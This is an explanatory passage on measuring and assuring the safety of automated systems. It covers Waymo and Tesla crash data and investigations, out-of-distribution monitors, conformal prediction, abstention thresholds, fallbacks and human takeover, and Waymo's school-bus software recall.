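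The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and seven with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

Other drivers probably ran into the Waymo car in most of those crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. The driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Abrupt braking could contribute to such a pattern, though Jang found no sign of this in how often the cars were stationary at impact.

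Waymo did this analysis of its own cars, using methods from peer-reviewed papers. These include *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo also publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation.

### Independent checks and objections

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22% of the 736 crashes. Excluding the rest removed the many trivial contacts that companies have to report and human drivers usually don't.

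Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, though allowing only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%.

The results differed widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because it covers only about 555,000 Waymo miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes.

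The San Francisco result is harder to explain because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, which may include quieter streets. The choice of benchmark can apparently change the size of the reduction greatly, so the direction of the result is more certain than any single percentage.

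IIHS still had to rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang used a language model to grade similar descriptions. In 46% of the crashes where a separate field named a police agency, the model classified the crash as not reportable and the description didn't mention the police. Omissions like these could make the IIHS count of Waymo crashes too low.

Critics have also questioned Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Teoh and colleagues call the approach reasonable, but point out that it assumes unreported human crashes resemble the minor crashes that driverless-car companies report. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%, so most of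 the reduction remains. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that difference. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag figure is a good answer because it shows the same 82% reduction as the injury figure.

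Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that human drivers are too low a standard because the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo responds that it wants to measure the change from present conditions, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven models. Newer vehicles are therefore unlikely to explain the reduction, but the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a careful driver.

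These results apply only to Waymo, the one company that publishes enough mileage, and to the kinds of road its cars have driven on. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

### A good average with a serious defect

A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still fail regularly in one rare situation, because rare situations have little effect on the average, as the error-rate table in the first section showed. The average also leaves out some failures.

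NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a school district in Austin documented 19 such cases, including one in which a pupil was still in the road. No one was hurt, so none of these cases counts as an injury crash. The defect would have shown up in the crash rate only after cars began hitting children.

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a section of a California freeway that was closed for construction. Six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from driverless freeway operation, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that earlier corrections had not stopped cars from entering closed sections, and that in previous disputes Waymo has pointed to its 95% reduction in serious crashes.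 That figure excludes freeways, so it doesn't show how the cars behave there. Even a figure that included freeways would not show whether the cars could recognise a closed lane.

A fleet's average rate of harm helps to decide whether it should be on the road, because it can be compared with the rate for the drivers it replaces. The failure rate in a particular situation helps to decide whether the maker must repair something, and a known, repairable danger to children needs repair however good the average is. Some defects bear on both decisions because they are serious enough to restrict where the cars may drive. The California DMV, for example, barred Waymo from freeways but let its service on ordinary streets continue. It will allow freeway driving again once Waymo has shown that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California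 DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

### What a factory sensor and a content filter can demonstrate

A factory can stage the events its camera must detect. Suppose workers enter the robot arm's area 20 times a day, or 5,000 times a year. At 30 seconds per trial, engineers can stage 3,000 entries in 25 hours. If the camera detects every one, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1 in 1,000 entries, which still allows five misses a year. To support a claim of less than one miss in ten years, the camera would have to detect all of 150,000 staged entries. That would take 1,250 hours of testing, with enough different people, clothes and postures to make the trials reasonably independent. If only 300 of the 3,000 entries involve kneeling workers, the upper bound on the miss rate for kneeling workers is 1 in 100.

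Adding a second safeguard, such as a light barrier, is usually more worthwhile than another 1,200 hours of testing. If each device misses 1 entry in 1,000 and they fail independently, both miss only 1 entry in a million. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in steam that also makes the barrier fail, both miss about 1 entry in 10,000. The engineers therefore have to test the two devices together in the conditions most likely to affect both.

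A content filter handles so many posts that its wrongful removals are easy to measure. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen removals and find 150 mistakes, the error rate is 15%, give or take about two percentage points. The company can repeat this check every week for each language its reviewers know.

Misses are much harder to measure. Suppose 1 post in 10,000 contains a threat. If reviewers check 3,000 posts that the filter allowed and find no threats, they can say that fewer than 1 in 1,000 allowed posts contain one. But a filter that removed nothing would pass the same check 74% of the time. To measure misses, the company needs a collection of known threats. If the filter catches all 300 in the collection, the company can say that it misses fewer than 1% of threats, but this only covers threats like those already found, and people who want to evade the filter will change their wording.

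The filter is easier to test than a car because an old post doesn't react to the filter's decision, so the company can run each new version on the same collection of posts within minutes. It should hide some of those posts from the developers and replace the hidden ones regularly, or the developers will gradually fit the filter to the test.

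## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in operation and falling back safely

No test programme covers every condition a system will meet, so developers often add a monitor that checks whether the system's judgements are still reliable during use. If the monitor raises an alarm, the system should switch to a fallback, which is a safer behaviour such as slowing down, stopping or handing the decision to a person. American regulators are investigating whether Tesla's monitor for poor visibility gives drivers enough warning.

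### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies only on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of this software, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

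On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the car never detects the vehicle ahead, it registers an empty lane, which looks like ordinary driving, so the monitor has to detect the poor image itself.

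Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla had said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the cameras' trouble with glare, a statement NHTSA noted when it closed the preliminary evaluation.

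The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes these could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) announced a separate audit of crash reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. The agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that poor visibility had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A driver watching the road could easily overlook a silent yellow message.

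For anyone buying or judging a monitor, NHTSA's most useful requests are those about its data. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the monitor, how many misses and false alarms each version produced, and where Tesla set the alarm threshold. It also asks whether changes that reduced false braking led to more misses, and which conditions the monitor cannot recognise at all. The questions about training data suggest that the monitor is a learned model. If so, its training data can lack the same cases as the data used to train the software it monitors.

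NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to submit eight of its answers, including those on driver alerts and false braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). The investigation was still open after mid-October, and NHTSA has not established a defect. An engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months and is usually the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

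### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Tesla's engineers could anticipate glare and fog. To detect conditions that nobody anticipated, a monitor needs a general measure of how far an input differs from the training data. Engineers mostly use four such measures.

The cheapest is the model's own confidence. The robot-arm camera's model computes a raw score for each label and converts the two into probabilities:

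probability of "person" = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a is the raw score for "person" and b is the raw score for "empty". Scores of 4 and 1 give "person" a probability of 95%. The monitor raises an alarm when the larger probability falls below a threshold. However, scores of −6 and −9 also give 95%, because only the difference between them matters. A model can therefore be confident about a picture that matches neither label well, so some methods use the larger raw score instead. Even so, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes using the probability alone as highly competitive with more elaborate methods.

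Another measure is distance in feature space. Just before its final step, the model has reduced the picture to a list of numbers, its features. Engineers record the average features of the training pictures for each label and how widely each feature usually varies. The monitor then measures how far a new picture lies from the nearest average, in units of that usual variation. For two features that vary independently,

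distance² = (difference 1 / spread 1)² + (difference 2 / spread 2)²

If the differences are 4 and 2 and the spreads are 2 and 0.5, the result is 4 + 16 = 20. The smaller difference contributes more because that feature rarely varies that much. The inspection system SuperADD uses a similar distance.

Engineers can also train several models with different random seeds and compare their outputs. D'Amour and colleagues found that such models can diverge on altered pictures, so disagreement can indicate an unfamiliar input. If five models put the probability of a person at 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%, the average is 50%, the same as if all five gave 50%. But agreement at 50% suggests an ambiguous picture rather than an unfamiliar one. This method can miss errors that the models share because they learn from the same data. If the overhead lamp predicts the label in every training photograph, all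 five may rely on the lamp and give the same wrong answer.

Reconstruction error requires a separate model, which learns to compress a picture into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The monitor measures the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. This difference tends to be larger for unfamiliar objects because the model is trained only on familiar pictures. But a plain surface is easy to rebuild even if the model has never seen it, so a sheet of cardboard in front of the lens might not trigger an alarm. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings of a related fault in models that estimate how probable a picture is, which sometimes rate unfamiliar pictures as more probable than familiar ones.

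Benchmark scores for these methods depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs are in the test. INP-Former, which detects defects by how poorly it reconstructs them, did far worse on the newer MVTec images than on the older ones. A team therefore can't use a detector's published score to estimate how well the detector will work in its own plant.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

Li and colleagues argue that tuning cannot fix these detectors as long as they depend on a model trained only on familiar inputs. They trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs using feature distance. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that separate them and represented dogs much like cats.

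A network trained on more than three classes should learn richer features, so Li and colleagues also tested four models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave a simple classifier an advantage that no real monitor has by training it on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but it still could not clearly separate the two on the harder test sets. Keeping only the most relevant features raised the AUROC of the distance method by more than ten points on average. However, the best features for one kind of unfamiliar picture made the method worse at detecting other kinds, so engineers could choose the right features only if they knew which kind to expect.

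Confidence measures how sure the model is of its choice among the labels it knows. It can therefore be low for a blurred photograph of a familiar scene, and high when a model trained on cats and dogs classifies an aeroplane as one of them. Li and colleagues count both as errors because they want to determine whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

Keeping a worker safe depends on catching wrong predictions, whether or not the input is unfamiliar, so an alarm on the blurred photograph is not an error. Confidence may therefore be more useful in operation than one would expect from its score as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. It still fails at both tasks when the model confidently misclassifies the aeroplane.

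How much the two questions differ depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs and the error rates. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and the error rate is 30% on those and 1% on the rest.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag 100 cases and catch 30 of the 129 errors, or 23%. It would still be useful, because a flagged case is 30 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. But the other 99 errors come from familiar inputs, for instance because of wrong labels, and no measure of unfamiliarity will catch them.

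### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For a target error rate of 5%, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside 999 labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means a bad prediction.
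3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950 as the threshold.
4. For each new case, keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 950th score is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. When the robot-arm camera gives "person" 10% and "empty" 90%, the set contains only "empty" and the arm may move. If the camera gives "person" 40% and "empty" 60%, the set contains both labels and the arm should stop.

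On average, the set will contain the right label for at least 95% of new cases, provided they come from the same source as the 999. This is because a new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the set contains the right label whenever the score takes one of the first 950. This holds even if the model is bad, but the set then contains both labels more often, so the arm stops more often.

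The 95% is an average over all possible sets of 999 calibration cases. With any single set, the true rate will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.3%.

A more serious limit is that the guarantee is an average over all kinds of cases. If people appear in only 3% of the photographs, a system could drop the label "person" from all of those and still meet the 5% target. For a safety function, engineers should therefore calibrate on photographs of people alone, which guarantees that the set includes "person" for at least 95% of them. They can do the same for kneeling workers if they have enough photographs. A 5% target needs at least 19 cases and a 0.1% target at least 999. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list.

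Drift breaks the guarantee because the new case no longer comes from the same source. Suppose the plant changes to dark blue overalls and only 80% of photographs of people now score below the old threshold. The miss rate has risen from 5% to 20%, but the calculation doesn't reflect this because the threshold still comes from photographs of orange vests. Engineers can recalibrate on new labelled cases. Some versions of the method adjust the threshold continuously, but they require feedback soon after each prediction on whether it was right. A factory can provide this by measuring its parts afterwards, but a self-driving car rarely gets feedback about objects it failed to detect.

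### How often to abstain

A system abstains when it withholds its answer and uses the fallback instead. With a higher confidence threshold, the system makes fewer errors but also withholds more correct answers. The table shows the effect for an imaginary assistant that receives 10,000 health questions and would get 1,000 wrong if it answered them all.

| Declines when confidence is below | Answers | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Correct answers withheld |
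|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never declines | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 9,500 | 660 | 6.9% | 160 |
| 80% | 8,500 | 310 | 3.6% | 810 |
| 95% | 6,000 | 60 | 1.0% | 3,060 |

Raising the threshold from zero to 50% prevents 340 errors and loses only 160 correct answers, so it is almost certainly worthwhile. Raising it from 80% to 95% prevents 250 errors but loses 2,250 correct answers, or nine for each error prevented. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a missing one. This could well be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a clinic's opening hours, so using one threshold for all questions is a poor choice.

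The 60 confident errors remain at every threshold in the table. If the recommended dose of a drug changes and the model still gives the old one with 97% confidence, there will be more of these errors, but the assistant won't decline more questions than before.

### When the fallback is dangerous

What a system should do after it abstains depends on what is moving and who is nearby.

| Fallback | What it needs in order to work | When it is dangerous |
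|---|---|---|
| A vehicle stops | A safe place and a way to reach it | In a live traffic lane or on a level crossing |
| A scanner halts a robot | A clear view of the approach and enough distance | When the arm is pressing on someone or holding a load that could fall |
| A content system declines or refers | Somewhere better for the person to turn, or a reviewer with time | When the question is urgent, or a threat stays up during the wait |

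Stopping a vehicle can be more dangerous than driving on. In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s stopped at night in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles struck them, and both drivers died. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla's filings list a driver-assistance system as verified to be engaged in both cases. Tesla redacted the crash narratives as confidential business information, so it is not publicly known whether the system stopped the cars as a fallback, braked for something that was not there, or stopped for another reason.

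A driver approaching such a car at 70 mph, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², needs

31.3 × 1.5 + 31.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 47 + 70 = 117 metres

and the 1.5 seconds begin only once the driver has realised that the car ahead is stationary. A loaded truck needs more.

False alarms can create the same hazard. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints that they braked automatically with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in the travel lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. A monitor that halts a vehicle on every doubtful reading would cause more such stops.

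Slowing down and pulling onto the shoulder is usually safer, but a car with blinded cameras can't use them to find the shoulder. Designers can keep a second kind of sensor for this purpose, or have the car store a safe path from the last few seconds of good images. NHTSA's document request to Tesla includes everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Its contents are not public, and the title alone is no evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Pulling over can do harm even when the sensors work, as when the Cruise car did so with a pedestrian underneath. Avoiding the condition altogether is often better, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off faster roads at risk of flooding.

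Factories have a simpler option, the safety laser scanner, which sweeps an infrared beam across the floor around a robot and measures how long the light takes to return. If anything enters a zone that the engineers have marked out, the scanner stops the robot. It does not learn from examples or distinguish a person from a box, so a missing case in the camera's training data can't affect it.

The zone has to be deep enough for the arm to stop before a person reaches it. Machinery safety calculations commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second:

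distance = 1.6 × (scanner's response time + robot's stopping time) + allowance for reach

If the scanner takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the robot arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, a person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres in that time. Allowing about another metre for the person's outstretched arm, the scanner's zone must begin about two metres from the hazard. The learned camera can then be used alongside the scanner, for example to slow the robot arm early so that the scanner has to stop it less often. If the camera fails, the plant loses production, but the scanner still stops the robot arm when someone enters the zone.

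The scanner can miss people. Its beam covers one height, so it may not detect someone leaning in above it, and a person already behind the robot may be outside the zone when a colleague presses restart. Placing the reset button where the whole area is visible helps with the second problem. Stopping the robot can also cause harm. If an arm has pinned someone against a conveyor, as one did in Goseong in 2023, halting it there keeps the pressure on the person, so the plant also needs a way to release the arm by hand. A vacuum gripper that loses power may drop what it is carrying.

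A chatbot or search summary can decline to answer without blocking anyone's way, so abstaining does little harm for most questions, but it can do serious harm in an emergency. In the emergencies that Agnoli and colleagues tested, Google's overviews usually gave suitably urgent advice to seek care, and a blanket refusal to discuss health would have removed that advice along with the errors. It is better to leave out the doubtful claim but still tell the person to call an ambulance. Moderation has no neutral option, because a doubtful post has to be either visible or hidden until a reviewer reads it. A service could leave suspected insults up but hide suspected threats against a named person, since a threat left up for a few hours does more harm than an insult.

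### People as the fallback

Many designs rely on a person to notice what the system missed or to take over on request. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when asked. The median was about 4.6 seconds when drivers were monitoring the system and 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine, and the slowest driver took almost 26 seconds. At 60 mph, a car covers about 120 metres in 4.6 seconds and 160 metres in 6.1. The requests were not urgent, and people can grab the wheel faster in an emergency, though they then have less time to understand the situation. Given any of these takeover times, an alert immediately before a crash, like those in the Tesla investigation, comes too late.

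Drivers may also be unable to respond. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of a Californian freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though they had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Tesla uses a cabin camera to detect inattention, but its owner's manual warns that this monitoring will not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes.

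Better automation can leave drivers less prepared to take over. A driver who has to correct the car every few miles stays alert, while one who has gone 5,000 miles without a correction has little reason to expect to make one. Because the driver's vigilance can fall as the car improves, it can't simply be added to the safety of the car alone.

In offices and factories, the corresponding problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Penquitt and colleagues found that suggested classes swayed annotators in a similar way on kitchen objects but not on cars and pedestrians. The bias therefore seems strongest where people are unsure, and a monitor refers those same cases to people. People can get even simple questions wrong, as when a remote assistant misinformed a Waymo car about a school bus.

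Workload adds to the bias. If the imaginary health assistant refers every question below 80% confidence to a reviewer, and a proper check takes three minutes, the 1,500 referrals take 75 hours. At a threshold of 95%, the 4,000 referrals take 200 hours. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day have only 80 hours, or 72 seconds per question at the higher threshold. They can keep up only by approving most of the model's drafts at a glance.

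A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by mixing cases with known errors into their queue, and it can reduce the bias by showing them the model's answer only after they have recorded their own. The share they catch may change the choice of threshold. The model would get 690 of the 1,500 questions below 80% confidence wrong. If reviewers correct 60% of those and introduce no errors of their own, the service still gives 276 wrong answers to these questions. With the 310 that the model gave with higher confidence, the total is 586 wrong answers in 10,000, nearly twice as many as the table suggests.

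## Finding the cause of a field failure and proving the repair

When an error gets past the model, its monitor and the person who should catch it, the maker has to find the cause, repair it and show that the repair works. Waymo updated its software after its cars passed stopped school buses, and again after they drove into closed freeway lanes, but both kinds of incident recurred.

### From incident to repair

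An investigation has seven steps:

1. Contain the hazard by keeping the system out of the situation it handles badly.
2. Preserve the logs, including raw sensor data, the exact software and map versions, and any exchange with remote staff.
3. Replay the event by running the recorded data through the same software, to confirm that the failure happens again.
4. Separate the possible causes by correcting one stage of the software at a time.
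5. Repair the cause that the replays point to.
6. Test the new version for new faults.
7. Measure the failure rate in the field, which means counting the occasions when the system could have failed as well as the failures.

Containment comes first because nobody needs to know the cause to do it. The fourth step is usually the hardest. Suppose a car stops for a school bus, then drives off while the bus's stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, is still out. Engineers might get these results from four replays:

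| Change to the replay | What the car does |
|---|---|
| None | Drives off |
| Engineers supply the correct class and signals for the bus | Drives off |
| Engineers restore the previous prediction software | Stays |
| Engineers switch off a rule against blocking other vehicles | Stays |

The car drives off even with correct information about the bus, so perception is not the cause. The failure happens only with both the new prediction software and the rule, so engineers could stop it by changing either. Changing the rule is probably safer, because if they only repaired the prediction software, a later update to it could bring the fault back.

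A replay becomes less reliable once the car behaves differently than it did in the recording, since the recorded bus and children can't react. This matters less for school buses than for most situations, because the right response is to stay still, and while the car does that, the recording still shows fairly well what would have happened.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Passing a school bus while children get on or off is illegal in all 50 American states. On 22 September 2025 an empty Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then drove across the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued along the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October because of a media report. The agency thought earlier incidents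 were very likely, given how many miles the cars were driving.

Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). These were in addition to the 19 cases in Austin.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that stop a car from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to clear the road. The features existed before the release but had not caused this behaviour.

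Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events, and on 30 October the company decided to issue an update outside its normal schedule. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November, the last of them eight weeks after the first known case. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

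A repair like this needs testing for new faults, because the old rule had a purpose. A team would want to know, for example, what the car now does when a fire engine comes up behind it while it waits for a school bus, or when a bus driver parks and forgets to fold in the stop arm.

Containment was the weakest step. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The suspension would have kept Waymo's cars out of service for more than eight hours every school day, but it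 would have prevented nearly all violations, including those the update could not prevent because Waymo had not found their cause.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after every affected car had received the update. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The district told Education Week (2026) that the violations continued in Austin.

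### One symptom, several causes

The August release probably doesn't explain even all the violations before the update. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the two districts had documented 25 incidents by late November. Some of the other 13 may have had the same cause but no citation that Waymo could match, but the earliest ones need another explanation.

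In the Atlanta case that prompted the investigation, the car approached the bus from the right. It may have been unable to see the stop arm, which is on the left side of a bus, although the bus also had flashing red lights and a crossing arm extended in front. Waymo's filing describes a car that slowed to 5 mph on the same date, while NHTSA describes one that stopped, so the two accounts may be of different events.

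A later case had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus picking up pupils on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, says the car was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

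Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered. This shows how low the human standard is here. If the video showed traffic moving freely, that might have misled the assistant, but this is speculation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses* reports that Austin had recorded at least 24 violations between the start of the school year and early February. In one, on 19 January, a car passed a bus while children were waiting to cross. Atlanta's count had risen to nine by the end of January. Waymo has not published the causes of most of these later cases.

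Waymo also held a data-collection day with Austin's school buses. More pictures of buses are a natural remedy for a system that learns from examples, but they would address only some of these causes.

| Cause | Would more bus pictures repair it? |
|---|---|
| Car recognised the bus but moved to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | No. The order of priorities was wrong |
| Prediction software misjudged what the bus would do next | Not single pictures. Recordings of buses waiting at stops might help |
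| Car could not see the stop arm from its position | Only if other visible cues, such as the crossing arm, were rare in the training data |
| Remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Partly. A better detector might not have needed to ask |

In the January case, the car must have detected a possible school bus, or it would not have sent a query to a human assistant. Training on pictures of Austin's buses in varied light might have let it identify the bus without help, but it would still have relied on one person's answer whenever its confidence was low. Waymo could reduce that risk without new training data by asking a second assistant before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or by making the car wait if its own cameras still detect a stop arm.

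### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

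The recall covered the 3,067 driverless cars that had received the faulty release. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, probably those of the recalled cars that are still in service, which would mean that 172 have left the fleet in a year. The query can't cover all Waymo's cars with that generation of the driving system, because Waymo reported 3,871 of them in June 2026. NHTSA made its original estimate of 2,000 before Waymo had supplied a count.

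NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the repair is weaker evidence against the repair than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. More cars also drove more miles in that year. The statement doesn't fit easily with the districts' public counts, which by early February included 25 incidents up to late November and only about eight after that. Either violations continued well beyond the dates the districts reported, or NHTSA is counting a different set of incidents.

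### What proof of repair takes

Suppose the repair counts as successful if fewer than 1 in 5,000 encounters lead to a violation, where an encounter is any occasion when a car meets a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. By the rule of three, Waymo would need

3 × 5,000 = 15,000 encounters

without a violation to show this with 95% confidence. With one violation it would need about 23,700. If the fleet met 300 stopped buses on each school day, 15,000 encounters would take 50 school days, or ten weeks. A car that meets the same bus at the same stop every morning adds less evidence than these figures imply, so the encounters should also cover many different stops and types of bus.

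The absence of citations since March can't establish such a rate, because it doesn't show how many buses the cars met. That period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it. In Austin, cameras on the buses record violations. The first known case of the priority fault, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation.

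If a share c of violations leads to citations, then after n encounters with no citations the upper bound is

violation rate ≈ 3 / (c × n)

| Encounters without a citation | Bound if every violation leads to a citation | Bound if one in four does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 125 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Waymo's statement fits every cell of this table equally well, but it is still decent evidence of an improvement. In autumn 2025 the priority fault alone led to 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate the cars would have received more than 30 in 20 school weeks, so something improved, unless police stopped issuing citations or the cars began to avoid school buses.

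Waymo could settle much of this from its own logs. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked the company how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that count, a reviewer could check a random sample of the recorded encounters for violations instead of waiting for citations. Waymo could also run every recorded encounter through each new release, which would partly solve the problem that an update resets the count. Such testing is worth doing because the August 2025 release changed the prediction software and broke the behaviour around school buses.

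A comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers needs to use the same denominator for both rates. Waymo's safety board looked at rates of human drivers passing school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall filing includes no figures.

### Freeway construction zones

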